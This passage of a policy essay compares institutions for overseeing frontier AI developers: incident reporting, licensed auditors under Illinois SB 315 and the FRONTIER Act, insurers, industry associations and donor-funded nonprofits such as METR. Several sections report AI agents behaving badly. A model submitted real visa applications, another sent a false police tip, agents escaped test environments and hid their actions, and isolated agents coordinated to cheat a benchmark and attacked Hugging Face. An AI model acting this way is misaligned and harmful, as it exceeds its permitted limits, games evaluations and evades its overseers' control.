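- extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use of its models;
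- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- specify which data developers must preserve, and require more reliable ways to trace an action to the AI agent responsible;
- pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports;
- require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

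This combination is more promising than a voluntary hub because it requires companies to report and gives them some protection when they do. The call for pilot programs is also sensible, since nobody has shown how much immunity an AI company would need before it disclosed an embarrassing near miss. Immunity that is too broad could shield serious negligence, and the FAA's exceptions for deliberate violations and repeat offenders are a useful starting point for limiting it.

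### Why AI developers are not pilots

The strength of the aviation evidence depends on how closely AI developers resemble pilots. Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS is the right model, partly because AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data. Airlines compete too, but a pilot's warning about a confusing chart doesn't help a rival airline compete. An AI company's account of how a model escaped its controls might reveal how the company trains and tests its systems.

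Removing names from incident reports protects pilots because there are many thousands of them. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so the technical details in a report may identify the company even after an analyst has deleted its name. Removing those details too would protect the company but leave other developers with little to learn from.

Employees resemble pilots in that they see the mistakes and do not own the company. But the FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which Wei and Heim describe as virtually non-existent in AI. An engineer who reports to an outside body also risks retaliation from an employer, which FAA immunity was never meant to prevent. Robusto, like Croxton and colleagues, therefore wants legal protection for whistleblowers alongside the hub.

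An AI scheme would also have to cover many more settings. Most aviation incidents involve one industry, while a general-purpose model can cause harm in a hospital, a bank or a government office. The close cooperation that made the FAA's programmes work could turn into regulatory capture, where an overseer comes to serve the firms it oversees. An agency that depended on the goodwill of only a few developers for its information would find it hard to offend any of them.

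The case for a non-punitive body still holds despite these differences. But they suggest that it should collect reports from employees and affected outsiders as well as companies, and that it needs a way to get information when a company refuses to provide it. The NTSB's subpoena power may be more relevant to AI than NASA's confidentiality.

### What Washington began in October 2026

In October 2026 the US federal government began building its own system for reporting AI incidents, prompted by Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was meant to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice version failed to load. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

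The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. At its first formal meeting, on October 15, it put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safeguards) and other problems. According to a White House account, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

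The next day NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not the incident affects anyone outside the company. It defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Hoefer adds that the document sets up channels for sharing information about control incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

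This definition is much better suited to learning than those in the state laws. The visa applications injured nobody and would be hard to fit into the states' definitions, but they look like a control incident. Coverage matters because the known cases may be a small fraction of the total. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Requiring immediate disclosure does little about incidents the company has not noticed. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company did not detect it until late September.

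This arrangement does not clearly separate learning from command. NIST is a plausible neutral recipient, but the NSA is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, and a senior defence official is designing the process. Michael has also vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. In November the Justice Department created a group to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement on AI. This group is also the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

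The FAA promised leniency in 1975 and still received no reports. The task force opened with a warning, and voluntary guidance from three agencies cannot give companies immunity from prosecution. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time would be as useful to a prosecutor or plaintiff as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Anthropic's report on the visa applications shows that companies will sometimes come forward anyway, though the State Department might well have traced those applications without its help.

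There is a good argument for giving security officials a direct role. If an agent is attacking other companies or someone has stolen a dangerous model, the government may need to act within hours, and a research agency that removes names and looks for patterns would be the wrong place to send the report. But reports of near misses seldom need so fast a response and could go to NIST alone, under a legal promise that enforcement agencies would not see who sent them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from early November, still listed the sharing of incident information as an area for future work. The task force has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle advanced AI, and Michael's process could still include a separate channel for these reports.

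## The case for licensed private auditors hired by developers

A private auditor could charge developers enough to hire the experts whom public bodies struggle to afford. It could also replace a test as soon as new models made it useless, while a legislature might take years to amend a law. Supporters of private auditing therefore want government to set safety goals and license the auditors, and want developers to choose and pay an auditor.

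Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such arrangements are common in other industries, where companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers, product testing laboratories and penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Publishing more information would not replace audits, because developers have good reasons to keep some safety details secret and outsiders need expertise to interpret them. Brundage and colleagues see auditing as a complement to regulation, since auditors need a meaningful standard to check against and companies need a strong reason to meet it. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and might gain from a law requiring audits, though that doesn't make the comparison with other industries wrong.

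### From regulatory markets to model legislation

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of "regulatory markets". The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a system in which government licenses private regulators and holds them accountable for safety standards, and developers must pay the regulators to oversee them. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, compares the arrangement to bank supervision and calls his version "private governance". The nonprofit Fathom then turned Ball's version into model legislation, a draft for lawmakers to adapt. Fathom calls the licensed bodies independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

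Hadfield would require developers to pay for oversight, but Fathom's later *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* makes certification voluntary. A voluntary scheme may be easier to pass into law, but a developer with something to hide can decline to be certified.

Fathom expects the market to reward safety because customers would trust certified products more. It also expects states to recognize one another's standards, as they do driving licences, which would create national rules without an act of Congress. But a developer might then seek certification in whichever state had the most lenient independent verification organizations.

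### Licence, audit and certificate

Fathom leaves many details to the government that adopts its scheme. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, supplies some of them. Together they suggest the following steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk. Fathom would have it take account of public feedback.
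2. A private organization applies for a licence. Under the House bill, it would submit a plan describing its tests, how it would keep them current, how it would get developers to correct deficiencies, and the qualifications of its staff. It would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry.
3. The developer chooses a licensed IVO and pays it.
4. The IVO turns the government's outcome into technical criteria and checks whether the developer meets them.
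5. If the developer passes, it receives a certificate, which Fathom says would signal a heightened standard of care.
6. The IVO withdraws the certificate if the developer's standards slip. The government withdraws the IVO's licence if the IVO loses its independence or does poor work.

A certificate could be especially valuable in court. People injured by an AI product can sue the developer for negligence, and the case may depend on whether the developer took reasonable care. A state could let developers offer their certificates as evidence of care, or go further and block negligence claims against certified developers altogether. Either rule would give developers a strong reason to join a voluntary scheme, but if an audit was careless, injured people might lose claims they would otherwise have won.

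IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that a June draft of the federal bill would also have shielded independent verification organizations (IVOs) from liability, removing one reason for them to be careful.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois has made audits compulsory without licensing the auditors. SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York ask large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment".

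The act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, sets these rules for audits:

- The developer hires a third-party auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's results.
- The developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other.
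- The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.
- The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published under the act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.
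- The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest among the staff who carried it out.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General.

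The developer redacts the report itself and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer only has to keep a copy until five years after it stops deploying the model. Another clause exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one. The Attorney General might get it through a lawsuit, but would have to decide whether to sue before reading it.

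The audit mainly checks whether the developer has published the framework the law requires and followed it. It also covers the act's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough, so a developer that follows a weak framework could get a favourable report.

The Attorney General can seek fines from a developer that breaches its own framework, so an unfavourable report could be expensive. This gives developers a reason to prefer auditors that are likely to overlook breaches, and Illinois has no licence to revoke if an auditor does overlook them. The requirement to follow generally accepted standards may not constrain auditors much either. "Generally accepted" has a settled meaning in accounting, but Brundage and colleagues describe standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors as nascent.

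### The federal bill

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require an annual compliance audit, much like Illinois's, for developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

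The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer could not withhold an unwelcome finding. It would also assess models that the developer used only internally and have to describe any limits on its access. These requirements improve on the Illinois rules.

The bill would also give the government more information about incidents. A developer would have to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, which the state laws do not require. It would also have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions. However, the clause on compliance audits gives the Under Secretary access only to redacted reports, so Congress would need to clarify which rule applies to audit reports.

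Its standard for adequate safeguards is more troubling. A developer would have to reduce risk until a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. An IVO's staff may be good at estimating whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but that does not qualify them to decide how much new medicine or economic growth would justify the danger. IVO schemes are meant to leave such choices to elected governments, but private verifiers would make them unless the Under Secretary's regulations were much more specific.

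Supporters consider this flexibility a strength. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, praises the bill for licensing organizations to assess the largest developers' frameworks instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. King works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball has also worked. Technical tests become outdated quickly, which is a good reason to keep them out of statute. But Congress could set a clearer limit on acceptable risk and let the IVOs decide how to test for it.

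The bill has changed considerably since June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the earlier draft made the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) responsible for licensing IVOs. The July text gave that job to the new Under Secretary. According to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, the July text would also have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict models in an emergency, including those used only inside a company. It would have prevented states from passing new laws on transparency, audits or incident reporting for frontier developers. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the limits on state laws and the lack of any route for whistleblowers.

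Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version would leave stronger state laws in place and still rely on IVOs, but it contains no binding federal safety standards (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Obernolte has not formally joined it. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use IVOs.

The revised bill is likely to lose some support because it lacks binding standards. In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for both mandatory independent audits and safety standards that the government sets and enforces.

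### The state schemes

States have tried to attract developers to private oversight with legal protection. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from tort lawsuits over harm they had caused if they met the standards of a private organization accredited by the Attorney General. The bill failed this session, but the Institute for Law and AI expects similar proposals to return.

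Connecticut went further in spring 2026, enacting a law that lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years. Their certificates would help companies in court, but a court could still hold a certified company responsible for harm, which makes the pilot a safer starting point than California's proposal. Virginia more cautiously ordered a study of the IVO model.

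| Scheme | Who approves the auditor | Why a developer would take part | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; the developer hires any auditor that meets the act's conditions | Fines for failing to hold an audit | Audits start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Under Secretary of Commerce licenses IVOs; nobody licenses compliance auditors | Legal duty | Revised bill before Congress |
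| California SB 813 | Attorney General | Shield from tort liability | Failed |
| Connecticut pilot | Consumer protection department, for up to five IVOs | Certificate helps in court | Enacted |

### Keeping auditors independent

Illinois's ban on financial interests prevents an auditor from owning shares in the developer it audits, but it doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer. An auditing firm might have only a few potential clients among the frontier developers, and losing one could threaten its survival. A ban on tying fees to results would not help much if the developer could hire someone else the following year.

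Brundage and colleagues also propose requiring auditors and developers to disclose their financial relationships, and standardising contract terms to make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor. Developers now usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues also call for credible oversight of auditors and urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they check.

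Regulations under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require IVOs to report their funding sources and revenue, and to check their staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry. Illinois only requires an auditor to disclose conflicts of interest in its report, after the developer has hired it.

Another proposal is a cooling-off period for people moving between AI companies and auditors. Without one, an auditor hoping for a job at the developer might hesitate to offend it, and a former employee might check their own work. But many of the people best qualified to audit a frontier developer have worked at one. Brundage and colleagues also want the number of auditors to grow quickly, and long cooling-off periods would make that harder. A ban on auditing a former employer would probably keep fewer people out of the profession than a ban on auditing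 any developer.

Even an independent auditor may be able to check very little, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit's result. They recommend AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. It is a time-limited audit of a system and relies heavily on what the company says. AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, uses more non-public information and covers risks across the whole company. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organizationally, and only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

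Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A developer may change its models or safeguards within weeks of an audit, but Illinois requires a new audit only once a year. Six-monthly reports, as in the FRONTIER Act, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend continuous automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest, with further reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

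### Developers choosing their own referees

The central objection is that developers would typically choose and pay the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that certify them. The Institute for Law and AI argues that this gives IVOs a financial incentive that may conflict with high safety standards. Competition could make this worse, because developers choosing among rival IVOs want to pass. The Institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers who misjudged the danger could lose their own money.

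Defenders reply that an IVO also risks losing its licence. Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act's power to revoke a licence when an IVO's work "does not hold up in the field". Under the July text, the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make.

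This is a clever rule because an IVO may lose a client by reporting a serious weakness, but could lose its whole business by concealing it. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence of an IVO whose methods had become obsolete, which would discourage IVOs from reusing old tests to save money.

The threat of losing a licence depends on the government discovering bad work. Catastrophic failures are rare, and a lenient IVO might collect fees for years before one exposed it. To catch the problem earlier, the Under Secretary's staff would need to recognize inadequate safeguards that the IVO had missed or ignored, but a main reason for using private auditors was that the government is short of people with that expertise. If only two or three IVOs were licensed, the Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke a licence and leave a developer with nobody to assess it.

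OpenAI has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support makes the bill easier to pass but is weak evidence of how strict the audits would be. A company might welcome a demanding audit it expected to pass, or a lenient one it could choose for itself.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. No federal law yet provides for licensing these auditors, and some developers may have to choose them before Congress acts. The first auditors hired would then have no federal licence to lose if they did poor work.

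## The case for insurers and industry associations

The argument for having insurers or an association of developers do the checking is that both lose money or reputation when something goes wrong, so they have a reason to look hard for danger beforehand. An insurer that overlooks a danger has to pay for the accident, whereas an auditor keeps its fee unless somebody finds out. Other developers may also suffer from one company's disaster, because customers and politicians can turn against the whole industry.

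### How an insurer reduces risk

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes the tools that insurers use:

- Pricing: a company that takes more care pays a lower premium.
- Conditions: the insurer refuses cover to a company that doesn't follow a safety standard.
- Inspection: the insurer audits or monitors the company while the policy runs.
- Claims: the insurer can refuse to pay if the company broke the terms, for instance through gross negligence. Past claims also show the insurer what tends to go wrong.

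The best historical example is workers' compensation. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Trout credits insurers with part of the decline, although factories were also changing for other reasons.

Insurance can also make people careless, because somebody else will pay for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) treats the question as a balance between two effects:

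net effect on safety = (care added by the insurer's efforts) − (care lost to moral hazard)

The result is more likely to be positive if companies were taking too little care to begin with. Trout thinks frontier developers take too little care because they are racing for an enormous market, their competitors get much of the benefit of any safety research they pay for, and a bankrupt company cannot compensate its victims.

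Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer but probably won't without government intervention. He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup in the AI insurance market, though he did the research before joining and the company did not fund it.

### Proposals for compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law and AI's plan to require liability insurance instead of developer-picked auditors would improve incentives, but the developer would still choose and pay the insurer unless the law said otherwise.

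Trout proposes a narrower mandate that would cover only catastrophic losses and push the leading developers towards a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. It would also ban "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Google and Microsoft already insure themselves this way. A captive could satisfy a badly drafted mandate while leaving the developer to inspect itself.

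In a mutual, developers would insure one another and pay premiums based on their own risk and activity. No single company would control the board. If developers refused to set one up, Trout suggests the government could require catastrophe cover and more or less force insurers to provide it jointly.

Two other proposals would spread the cost of a catastrophe differently. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that each developer should bear part of the cost of a competitor's catastrophe, which would give developers a reason to monitor one another and perhaps form mutual insurers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests requiring developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up collateral and receive regular payments, but could lose the collateral if a defined AI catastrophe occurred.

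### Losses too large to insure

Neither a company nor its insurer can lose more than it owns. According to the CSIS think tank report *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. The specialist AI policies now on sale pay at most $25–50 million per customer. For comparison, Trout puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at about $10 billion and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at about $16 trillion.

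Government can cover losses above some limit, as it does for nuclear power, and CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI. This would keep insurers in the market. But an insurer that pays only the first few billion dollars has no financial reason to reduce losses beyond that amount, though it still has a reason to make a catastrophe less likely.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) would have government insure developers directly and charge a fee for each large training run. The nuclear scheme set its fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so taking more care after the plant was designed didn't make the fee any lower. Trout would base AI fees on a regular survey of experts, including the developers, using a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and also predicts what the other experts will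 say. The main part of the score for an answer is:

score = log(share of experts who gave the answer ÷ share predicted to give it)

If 20% of experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a hundred, and the group had predicted that only 10% would, that answer earns a positive score. The method works because people who sincerely hold a view tend to expect it to be more widely shared than other people do, which makes sincere answers more common than the group predicts. A developer would still want to understate the risk to lower its fee, so Trout suggests ignoring the developer's answers when calculating that fee.

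The method rewards experts for honesty, but they can still be wrong about a disaster that has never happened. No payment scheme works for the very worst outcomes, and Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.

### Competition and missing information

Insurers compete for customers, and a developer may prefer the insurer that requires the fewest inspections. Trout cites earlier research on insurers that underpriced risk to win market share, or encouraged box-ticking and the hiding of information. This is why he wants a single specialized insurer. A monopoly would have no rivals to undercut, but it would also lack the competition that supporters of private oversight expect to keep standards up to date.

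The shortage of claims data is a more familiar objection, but probably a weaker one. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers had almost no accidents to learn from, yet their estimate of one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation turned out to be roughly right. The latest government estimate at the time was one per 20,000 years. Trout adds that testing an AI system to its limits is far cheaper than doing the same with a reactor.

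But unlike reactors, AI systems change every few months. Trout accepts that this is a serious problem, but points out that cyber insurers, who used to rely on annual questionnaires, now scan their customers' systems continuously. Something similar is beginning for AI agents. According to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), AIUC and the accountants' body AICPA now offer a combined check of a company's controls and its agents, with new tests every quarter.

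Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* is less hopeful about insurers. An external scan cannot show what an agent has authority to do or what happens when it makes a bad decision. Customers resist giving insurers internal data because they worry that the insurer will use it to dispute a claim. Insurers may not want the data either. The article, whose author worked in cyber insurance, explains that an insurer that finds a weakness and fails to act on it can face a claim itself, so it may be "better not to know". This undercuts the main argument for insurers, that losing money in accidents gives them a reason to look for weaknesses, because looking can create a new liability.

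A liability insurer pays for harm only when its customer is legally responsible. Trout reports that some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. A liability insurer could therefore make incident reporting worse. Trout recommends transparency rules and no-fault liability for catastrophes. Under no-fault liability, the developer would have to pay whether or not anyone could prove negligence, so the insurer would save much less by hiding the cause of an accident.

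### Insurers are pulling back

Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI, even as scholars discuss giving them a larger role. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and agents, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and CSIS cites an April report that state commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests. Most existing business policies are still assumed to cover AI, so the exclusions will matter more as companies renew them.

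These policies mainly cover businesses that use AI, and some insurers are instead offering explicit AI cover. Still, the withdrawals are a bad sign for compulsory insurance. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect it, and if developers could not buy the required cover, the mandate would act as a ban.

CSIS thinks the most basic problem is that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. It recommends a national incident database modelled on aviation's and wants government to license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to supply insurers with reliable assessments. Compulsory insurance could work alongside such audits if the insurer chose the auditor.

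### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The strongest precedent for an industry association is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators had misread what was happening. Much the same happened at Three Mile Island, whose operators had never received an effective warning about the Davis-Besse event. One of INPO's first jobs was to collect reports of such events and send the lessons to every plant.

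INPO also inspects plants. All American nuclear operators belong to it, and the process works roughly as follows:

1. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies' plants visits a site. They watch people work as well as reading records.
2. The team tells the plant's managers what it found and how the best plants handle the same problem.
3. INPO gives the plant a rating from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the rating.
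4. The chief executives of the industry meet every year and learn how the plants have done. A chief executive with a poor rating has to sit among others whose businesses his plant could endanger.
5. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, requires INPO membership and takes ratings into account in its premiums.

Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), shows the strength and limits of this pressure. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough improvement. In 1987 the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then sent a damning account of the plant's management to the board of the company that ran it, and the company's top leaders soon left. Peer disapproval became much harder to ignore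 after the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

American nuclear plants have become far safer since then. Trout says serious safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold and gives insurers much of the credit. INPO, the insurers and the NRC were all active during this period, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The system has also missed problems. INPO and the NRC had both been visiting Davis-Besse for years when workers there found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the reactor's steel lid.

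AI developers meet only some of the conditions that helped INPO:

| Condition | Nuclear operators | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes, as Three Mile Island showed | Probably |
| Few enough leaders for personal pressure | Yes | Yes |
| Little rivalry over secrets | Mostly; many utilities were regional monopolies | No |
| Inspectors from the industry visit every member | INPO | None |
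| A mutual insurer rewards good results | Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited | None |
| A regulator can stop operations | NRC | In the EU, the AI Office can restrict or withdraw models; the US has no dedicated regulator |

The first condition is the most encouraging, because pressure for new safeguards fell on the whole industry after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But Trout warns that each developer would still prefer its competitors to pay for the safety work that protects everyone's reputation. INPO overcame this problem with inspections that showed who was doing too little.

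Secrecy, which also discourages AI companies from sharing incident reports, would be harder to overcome. An engineer visiting another utility's plant could learn to run their own better without taking the other utility's customers, but an engineer visiting a rival AI company might learn how to train a better model. An association could use its own permanent staff instead of competitors' employees, but it would lose some of the expertise and personal pressure that peers bring. It might also have to publish more than INPO does, because the public couldn't tell a strict association from a lenient one if ratings were confidential.

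### What AI developers do together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. This sharing resembles INPO's work on operating experience and could help one developer avoid another's mistake. The agreement does not include inspections or ratings, so members depend on one another's willingness to disclose.

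On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
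2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), but none of the accord's four layers of checks provides for that. Each company's own staff do the first two checks and its directors do the fourth. For the third, each company is to "partner with" an outsider, in the wording quoted by the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly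 to set standards, and these meetings could grow into something like INPO, but the companies did not agree to inspect one another.

The accord says very little about the external auditor, the only check from outside the company. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. As in Illinois, the auditor has to judge only whether the developer's safeguards are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. Findings from the four layers go to the company's board, with no duty to pass them to the government, the public or other developers.

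The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. Trump said he would name somebody to oversee the agreement and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The White House's AI task force has since set December 31 as the deadline for hiring external auditors. The deadline makes it easier to see which companies have not hired an auditor, but each developer still picks its own, and no insurer or competitor has to pay if the auditor misses something.

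## The case for nonprofits that take no developer money

A private auditor can lose a client by reporting a serious failure, and a regulator can lose the support of the politicians who set its budget. A nonprofit funded by donations runs neither risk. Supporters argue that this leaves it free to publish its findings, even if they embarrass a developer or a government.

The best-known example is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Elizabeth Barnes of METR had earlier written that it was open to gifts from individual employees, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these gifts below half of its funding. METR's donors now include charitable foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane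 Street and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. It also earns a little from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office, which has since sent formal questions to two of the developers METR studies.

Rival developers have shown METR material they would probably not show one another. For a May 2026 report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping from test environments or hiding what they had done.

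METR has also publicly disagreed with a company that gave it access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### The Hugging Face investigation

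The breach of Hugging Face has been the hardest test of this approach so far. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of AI agents could hack software, using a benchmark in which many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first signs of trouble.

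OpenAI then invited in two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They describe their terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026):

- METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models, which it needed to analyse the data.
- The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits.
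- OpenAI set the dates they could examine, June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the data they reviewed came from July 7 or later.
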